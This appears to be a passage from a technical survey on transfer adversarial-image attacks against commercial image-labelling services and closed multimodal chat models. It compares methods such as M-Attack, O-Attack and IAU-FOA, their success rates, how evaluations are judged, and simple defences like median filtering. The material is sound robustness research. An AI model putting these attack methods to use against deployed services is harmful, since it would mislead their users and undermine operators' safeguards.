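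### The Clarifai test

In 2016, Liu and colleagues ran the first transfer attack with ImageNet photographs on a commercial image-labelling service, Clarifai, which used its own training data and labels. Papernot and colleagues had already attacked commercial services, but those services hosted classifiers that Papernot's team had trained on its own data.

Liu and colleagues sent Clarifai 100 original photographs and 400 altered ones. They made 200 of the altered images with untargeted attacks and 200 with targeted attacks, using VGG-16 as the surrogate for half of each set and an ensemble of four networks for the other half. They judged the returned labels by eye and found them correct for all the originals.

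Most of the untargeted images fooled the service, though the paper gives no exact rate. Of the targeted images, 57% of those made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on the ensemble got labels unrelated to the original subject. Labels close to the target appeared for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images. For example, the service labelled a pug altered to look like a sea lion as "sea seal", "ocean", "head", "sea" and "cute".

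Noise damage may partly explain the 57% and 76%, because the perturbations were large and the researchers didn't send Clarifai any randomly altered images for comparison. It can't easily explain the 18%, since noise wouldn't make Clarifai label a pug as a seal. The 18% also falls within the range the ensemble attacks achieved in the laboratory.

### Four services and 180 settings

Mao and colleagues tested services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu on a much larger scale. The two tasks were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female, though Google's service didn't offer the second.

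For each task, the researchers altered 200 photographs under 180 settings, producing 36,000 images. Most settings used a ResNet surrogate with 18, 34 or 50 layers. The surrogate was either fine-tuned from a network pretrained on ImageNet or trained from scratch, using plain, augmented or adversarial images. With nine attacks, these choices give 162 settings. The other 18 presumably come from running the nine attacks on VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

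The attacks included FGSM, its iterative version PGD, and several that search for the smallest perturbation needed to fool the surrogate. The study left out momentum and image transformations, although both were several years old by 2022. The budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, and the researchers acknowledge that the noise was sometimes visible.

The table gives percentages for the object task. The second column averages the results of all nine attacks across the ResNet surrogates. The FGSM figures are estimates from the coefficients of the paper's regression, which treats the effects of service and attack as additive. For the last column, the researchers randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate.

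| Service | Correct class lost, all attacks | Correct class lost, FGSM (estimate) | Correct class lost, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 30 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 26 | 36.7 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 14 | 16.5 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 14 | 25.4 |

These rates probably include mistakes that the services would have made on the unaltered images. The three attacks that look for the smallest perturbation each average about 9% across the four services by the same estimate. Such small changes rarely transfer, so most of that 9% probably comes from those mistakes. Mao and colleagues also warn against ranking the services by these figures, because their label sets and thresholds differ.

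The random patterns are a more serious problem for the study. FGSM also changes almost every value by 0.1, yet the random patterns did better than the FGSM estimate on all four services. The comparison isn't exact, since the random patterns had already fooled an unspecified surrogate. But at this budget, much of FGSM's success with ResNet surrogates could come from the amount of noise rather than from weaknesses the surrogate shares with the service.

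In the face task, the services labelled 2.8% to 8.2% of the altered images of women as men, and 3.6% to 11.7% of the altered images of men as women. Amazon had the lowest rate for both errors.

### Which laboratory findings held

One-step attacks beat iterative ones, as they often had in the laboratory. FGSM averages 21% across the four services and PGD 14%, by the regression estimate. Another one-step attack, which moves the image towards the surrogate's least likely class, averages 22%, and its iterative version 14%. Mao and colleagues conclude that attacks that use too much information about the surrogate transfer worse, and advise companies to test their services with FGSM first. That advice looks outdated now that iterative attacks with momentum or transformations do much better than FGSM in laboratory tests.

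The size of the perturbation may also explain why some attacks succeed more often than others. The L2 norm measures the perturbation's overall length. If an attack changes all 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 colour image by 0.1, the L2 norm is about 89. If it changes only a quarter of them by that amount, the norm is about 44, although the largest change is still 0.1. Mao and colleagues found that the L2 norm had a correlation above 0.8 with the misclassification rate, while the correlation for the largest change reached only 0.41. Once they removed the part of the largest change that the L2 norm explained, the remaining correlation was slightly negative. However, most of the attacks had the same largest change, so that measure varied too little to explain much of the difference between them.

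Three other laboratory findings failed or needed changes:

- **Simpler surrogates are better.** Demontis and colleagues had found this with small networks. In the object task, the three ResNet depths performed about equally. VGG-16 did 7.8 points better than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. With only one or a few trained networks at each depth, that gain could be a quirk of this VGG-16 and not an effect of depth.
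- **VGG networks are the best surrogates.** Mao and colleagues found no architecture that dominated. By the regression estimates, VGG-16 averages about 22%, but the other three VGG networks average 14%, the same as the ResNets.
- **A wider gap between the top two logits helps transfer.** On Amazon's service, raising the required gap from 60 to 200 lost about a quarter of the adversarial images without improving the success rate of the rest. The gap between the top two probabilities predicted success better.

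Pretraining made the surrogates about five percentage points more accurate. It lowered the misclassification rate on the services by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by two points. The matching rate is the share of altered images for which the service returns a label that fits the surrogate's wrong answer.

That rate averaged from 2.9% on Baidu to 10.0% on Google. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that targeted attacks can work on real services, but the evidence is weak because most of the attacks didn't aim for a particular label, and a broad label such as "sports" could match both the correct class and the wrong one. The earlier Clarifai test gave better evidence.

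### Newer attacks on the services

Zhao and colleagues included Google Cloud Vision in their comparison of 23 attacks. They sent it 100 images per attack and counted any change in the top label as a success. The table compares some of these success rates, in per cent, with those on ViT. GAPF, like CDA, is a perturbation generator.

| Attack | ViT | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.2 | 55 |
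| MI-FGSM | 31.4 | 61 |
| DI | 36.9 | 65 |
| Admix | 26.5 | 67 |
| FIA | 61.8 | 74 |
| CDA | 82.1 | 86 |
| GAPF | 72.5 | 94 |

With 100 images, a success rate of 65% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the test is too small to rank MI-FGSM, DI and Admix. GAPF's lead over PGD is far too large to be due to chance. *StyLess* (2023) used 1,000 images on the same service and also counted a change in the top label as a success. A combination of momentum, shifts, resizing and brightness changes succeeded on 75.6% of images, and the paper's own addition raised this to 85.2%.

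A service with many overlapping labels can easily switch its top label from "Sports" to "Sphere", and neither paper reports how often ordinary noise would cause such a switch. PGD's 55% therefore doesn't mean that Google's service is easier to fool than ViT.

A test by Liu and Wang, in a 2025 paper they later revised, shows how much the rule matters. They attacked services from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each cell gives the percentage success rate for the top label, then for the top five labels.

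| Attack | Baidu | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 65.9 / 41.8 | 45.5 / 18.2 | 54.9 / 20.1 |
| ILA | 60.7 / 35.3 | 36.3 / 11.6 | 50.9 / 17.3 |
| BSR | 85.2 / 71.1 | 87.5 / 71.2 | 72.9 / 42.6 |
| BPA | 85.8 / 72.7 | 86.8 / 68.4 | 78.6 / 53.3 |
| BSR with LI-Boost | 89.3 / 77.7 | 92.5 / 81.2 | 81.3 / 55.2 |

LI-Boost, Liu and Wang's own method, averages gradients over copies of the image in which only the perturbation has shifted by a few pixels.

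The stricter rule cuts MI-FGSM's rate on Alibaba from 45.5% to 18.2%, close to the estimate of 14% for FGSM in Mao and colleagues' study. BSR still reaches 71.2%. The attacks that study left out therefore seem to make a large difference on real services, even with a smaller budget. The attacks also rank in a similar order to the one found in the laboratory.

In another test from 2025, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports that its attack beat rival attacks on Baidu's service by at least five percentage points. The test used 60 images, so five points amounts to three images.

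### Choosing the label on Google's service

Targeted tests usually count a success if the chosen label, or one with a similar meaning, appears anywhere in the list that Google returns. Qin and colleagues used this rule on 500 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their baseline, which combines several transformations with momentum, succeeded on 232 images. A version of their flatness-seeking attack, RAP, succeeded on 342, or 68.4%.

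*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) shows how loosely a service's labels can be matched to the target class. Its generator attack, M3D, succeeded 61% of the time when the target was "bulldog", but any response that included "Dog" counted. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so unless the researchers excluded dog photographs, roughly one image in nine would have counted as a success without an attack. For "parachute", which required the label "Parachute", the rate was 23%. Over all five classes tested, M3D averaged 38% and an older generator 12%.

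*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) followed the same procedure and reached an average of 70% with several surrogates. Some attacks also produce the chosen label with high confidence. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, Google's service gave an altered photograph the chosen label, "American lobster", with a confidence of 0.89.

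## Field tests on commercial multimodal models

A multimodal model such as GPT-5.4 takes a picture and a question and replies in sentences. Unlike a classifier, it has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker can't pick a class and raise its logit. Instead, the attacker usually picks a second picture, called the goal picture, and tries to make the model describe the first as if it were the second.

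### Why CLIP can stand in for a chat model

In most multimodal models, a vision encoder turns the picture into features, and a language model uses those features to write the answer. If a perturbation changes them enough, the language model receives features that describe a different scene.

Companies rarely reveal which encoders they use, but many multimodal models are built on pretrained public encoders such as CLIP (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. Its features therefore describe whole scenes rather than 1,000 categories. Anyone can download several versions of CLIP.

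Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured how closely CLIP resembles the encoders in two open multimodal models, LLaVA and InternVL. Their measure is high when two networks represent the same pictures as similar to one another. Some CLIP layers shortly before the last one matched the other encoders better than the last layer did. This fits the earlier finding that a surrogate's last layers transfer poorly. Only the company that owns a closed model can run the same check on it.

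### Matching features instead of changing a label

Let $x$ be the original picture, $x_g$ the goal picture and $E_1$ to $E_M$ the surrogate encoders. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),\, E_i(x_g)\big)$$

Suppose an encoder produces two features, with values (4, 1) for the original picture and (1, 3) for the goal picture. Their cosine similarity is 0.54. A perturbation that changes the original's features to (2, 3) raises the similarity to 0.96, although the picture looks almost the same to a person. The attack resembles ILA, the feature-level attack that enlarges an existing feature change, but it takes its direction from another picture instead of an earlier attack.

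### From Bard to M-Attack

In *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), Dong, Chen and colleagues tried to make Google's chatbot Bard misdescribe pictures. They combined the ensemble attack CWA with random changes to the pictures' frequencies, and showed that perturbations made on public models could transfer to a closed chatbot.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) re-ran that attack on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It failed on all 100 pairs of pictures with every model. This doesn't contradict the Bard result, because they required the model's answer to match a goal picture, which is much harder than causing a mistake of any kind.

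In 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced M-Attack, which made matching a goal picture practical. At each step it takes a random crop of the altered picture, enlarges it and moves the crop's features towards those of the goal picture. This spreads evidence for the goal across the picture, much as the Everywhere attack does for a class. The paper's title gives a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

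Later tests gave lower figures. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, measured a success rate of 68.1% for M-Attack on GPT-4o and 23.0% on GPT-5.4. The GPT-4o figure may be lower than earlier ones because the study used a different success rule or because the service had changed. The study tested both models under the same rules, so GPT-5.4 is harder to fool than GPT-4o with this attack.

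### O-Attack on ten commercial models

Nie and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They paired 1,000 photographs from the 2017 contest with 1,000 goal pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The attacks ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255. Each target model described the altered picture and the goal picture, and a language model scored how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success.

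Their own attack, O-Attack, uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates. It matches features from several late layers instead of only the last, randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the attack, and favours perturbations that work equally well on all the surrogates and crops. It also uses captions of both pictures. M-Attack uses the same three surrogates. Its successor, M-Attack-V2, averages over many crops and adds a fourth CLIP encoder, and MPCAttack adds encoders trained in other ways. The table gives success rates in per cent.

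| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 46.5 | 43.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Grok | 37.6 | 79.6 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9 | 51.4 | 45.5 | 64.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2 | 83.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |
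| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1 | 59.8 | 53.6 | 62.3 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0 | 46.3 | 47.2 | 70.6 |
| Average | 36.2 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 77.1 |

O-Attack comes first on every model. It beats the better of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack by 31 points on GPT-5.4, 23 on Step and 13 on MiniMax, but by at most about six points on the other seven.

The models described as commercial also differ widely. Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5 have public weights, so an attacker could compute their gradients directly. The Gemini model is a small, cheap version. Nie and colleagues call the Grok model 4.3 in their results but list Grok 4.1 Fast among the models they queried, so it is unclear which one they tested.

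Part of O-Attack's lead over MPCAttack comes from using more computation. At its full setting, O-Attack averages over ten crops per step and takes about 245 seconds per picture on one graphics card. Its average on six of the ten models (GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi) is 81.4%, compared with 69.7% for MPCAttack, which takes about 79 seconds. With three crops, O-Attack takes about 86 seconds and averages 71.7%, so its lead shrinks from about 12 points to two when the running times are nearly equal. More computation can't explain the lead over M-Attack-V2, which takes even longer than the full O-Attack and averages 69.2%.

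Using more surrogates helps, as it does against classifiers, but O-Attack averaged 60.0% across the six models even with a single CLIP encoder. Yuan and colleagues tried four other attacks with one small CLIP encoder, and none succeeded more than 23% of the time on any of three closed models. The difference could come from the attack or the choice of encoder.

### Smaller perturbations

On the same six models, O-Attack's average success rate is 47.7% at a budget of 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. M-Attack's average rises from 12.2% at the smallest budget to 39.7% at the largest. A smaller budget protects some models much more than others. O-Attack's success rate drops from 79.7% to 25% on Kimi K2.5, but only from 77.2% to 52% on GPT-5.4.

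The rates for individual models at the two smaller budgets are all whole numbers, which suggests that Nie and colleagues used about 100 pairs there instead of 1,000. The smaller sample could have shifted the rates noticeably. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, three attacks each did about ten points better on a sample of 100 pairs than on all 1,000. The fall in the rates with a smaller budget is too large to be a sampling effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

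### More reasoning doesn't help much

Many newer models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A model could use this reasoning to notice that a picture looks odd, and a few did in Nie and colleagues' examples, describing an altered picture as surreal or digitally manipulated.

Nie and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 over five levels and found no consistent drop in O-Attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high effort. They conclude that reasoning can strengthen the attack, but if this test also used about 100 pictures, the six-point rise could easily be chance.

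Yuan and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they tested 1,000 pairs per model. The table gives the success rate of their own attack, FRA-Attack, in per cent.

| Target | Standard | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8 | 51.0 |

They suggest that the attack takes effect before reasoning starts. That seems right, since a language model that receives features of an elephant has little evidence that the image shows anything else.

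### What a score above 0.5 means

All the success rates so far in this section depend on a language model's rating of how similar two short descriptions are. Nie and colleagues instructed the model to give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 to those that share only a general theme. They also told it to ignore fine details.

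An attack can therefore succeed when the answer mixes the original and target images. In one example, the original showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a grassy field. Claude described three sheep looking out of the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. This description fits neither image, but it would probably count as a success because its main subject is sheep.

The judge rarely matches unrelated pictures, though. An older attack called COA, which barely works on these targets, averaged 0.6% in the same test. It would have scored much higher if false matches were common.

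A stricter threshold lowers the rates a great deal. Wang, Ma and colleagues applied several thresholds to the same answers. PRAF-Attack is their own method, which matches features from intermediate layers and starts with a coarse version of the goal picture before adding detail. These are the results on GPT-5.4, in per cent:

| Attack | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
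| M-Attack | 23.0 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 36.9 | 19.7 | 13.7 | 5.5 |
| MPCAttack | 38.3 | 19.6 | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| PRAF-Attack | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 |

On GPT-5.4, which is hard to attack, a third of PRAF-Attack's successes at the usual threshold scored no higher than 0.6, as did more than half of M-Attack's. PRAF-Attack's success rate also drops under a stricter threshold on GPT-4o, from 92.5% at 0.5 to 54.3% at 0.8.

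The right threshold depends on the harm. If a shop's AI assistant mistakes a camera for a bus, the colour it reports for the bus hardly matters, and 0.5 is reasonable. If an attacker needs the model to report a particular scene accurately, 0.8 is more suitable, though it may be too strict because two accurate descriptions of one picture can emphasise different things. Scoring two separate descriptions of the same unaltered picture would show how often this happens.

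M-Attack's scores, at least, are fairly repeatable. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nie and colleagues measured 42.8%, Jia and colleagues 42.5% and Yuan and colleagues 42.1%. For M-Attack-V2 on the same model, Nie and colleagues got 76.4% and the other two teams about 63%, so comparing attacks using scores from different papers can easily be off by ten points or more. Yuan and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 without its extra goal pictures, which may explain their lower figure.

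### Questions with known answers

Nie and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on similarity scores. They took 300 pictures from VQA v2, a collection of photographs with questions and human answers, and altered them towards 300 goal pictures. They then asked the six models questions about the original photographs and compared their answers with the human ones.

Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the unaltered photographs to 29.3% after M-Attack, 22.0% after MPCAttack, and 16.1% after O-Attack. O-Attack lowered accuracy on every model, for example from 69.6% to 21.9% on GPT-5.4 and from 45.2% to 7.4% on Claude.

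This is the strongest evidence that the perturbations seriously disrupt the models' image recognition, and a lenient judge can't have produced it. It also shows that the attack doesn't depend on one prompt, since nobody optimised the pictures for these questions.

The question test shows that a model no longer recognizes the original content, but unlike the similarity score, it doesn't show whether the model recognizes the goal picture instead. M-Attack removed about half of the correct answers, but it reached the goal on only 39.7% of pictures in the main test on the same models. Some altered pictures apparently become hard to read without turning into anything else. As in the Clarifai test, ordinary damage from the noise could also account for part of the drop in correct answers.

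### Newer models and simple defences

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer models. Their attack, IAU-FOA, matches groups of image patches as well as whole-picture features, and varies the picture's brightness and colour balance as it runs. They used 1,000 pairs and counted scores of 0.5 or more as successes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Target | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
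|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The results on the five newer models are a fairer test of IAU-FOA than its results on earlier models, because Jia and colleagues did not use the newer models to choose its settings. They chose the settings by how well they worked on six other commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

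Newer models aren't always harder to fool. IAU-FOA succeeded on 69.6% of pairs with GPT-5.5 and somewhat less often with OpenAI's three newer models. Its success rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Jia and colleagues also cleaned the pictures before sending them to the six earlier models. On a sample of 100 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% with no defence. Saving the picture as a JPEG of ordinary quality lowered this only to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%, and a trained purification network called DISCO lowered it to 58.7%. A service could add a median filter with little extra computation, but it would blur fine detail in every customer's picture, and an attacker who knew about it could include it in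 the attack.

Querying the target model seems to add little to an attack's success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, covered parts of a picture, watched how a model's descriptions changed, and concentrated the perturbation where the changes were largest. When they used an open model for this step and never queried the target, the success rate was up to 93% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they used the target itself, it was up to 97%. Both figures are best cases, so the four-point difference is only a rough estimate of what querying adds.

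In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent targets, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in November 2026. They trained a network called SPARK to propose a first perturbation from the two pictures, and an existing attack then improves that perturbation. Starting from SPARK's proposal instead of random noise raised the success of a strong version of PRAF-Attack on these three models by 4.4 points. On six open models, 50 steps from SPARK's proposal worked slightly better than 300 steps from noise (63.4% against 61.6%), so the attack is also starting to need less computation. The tests described here don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the differences between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 make it risky to assume that either would give the same results as its predecessors.
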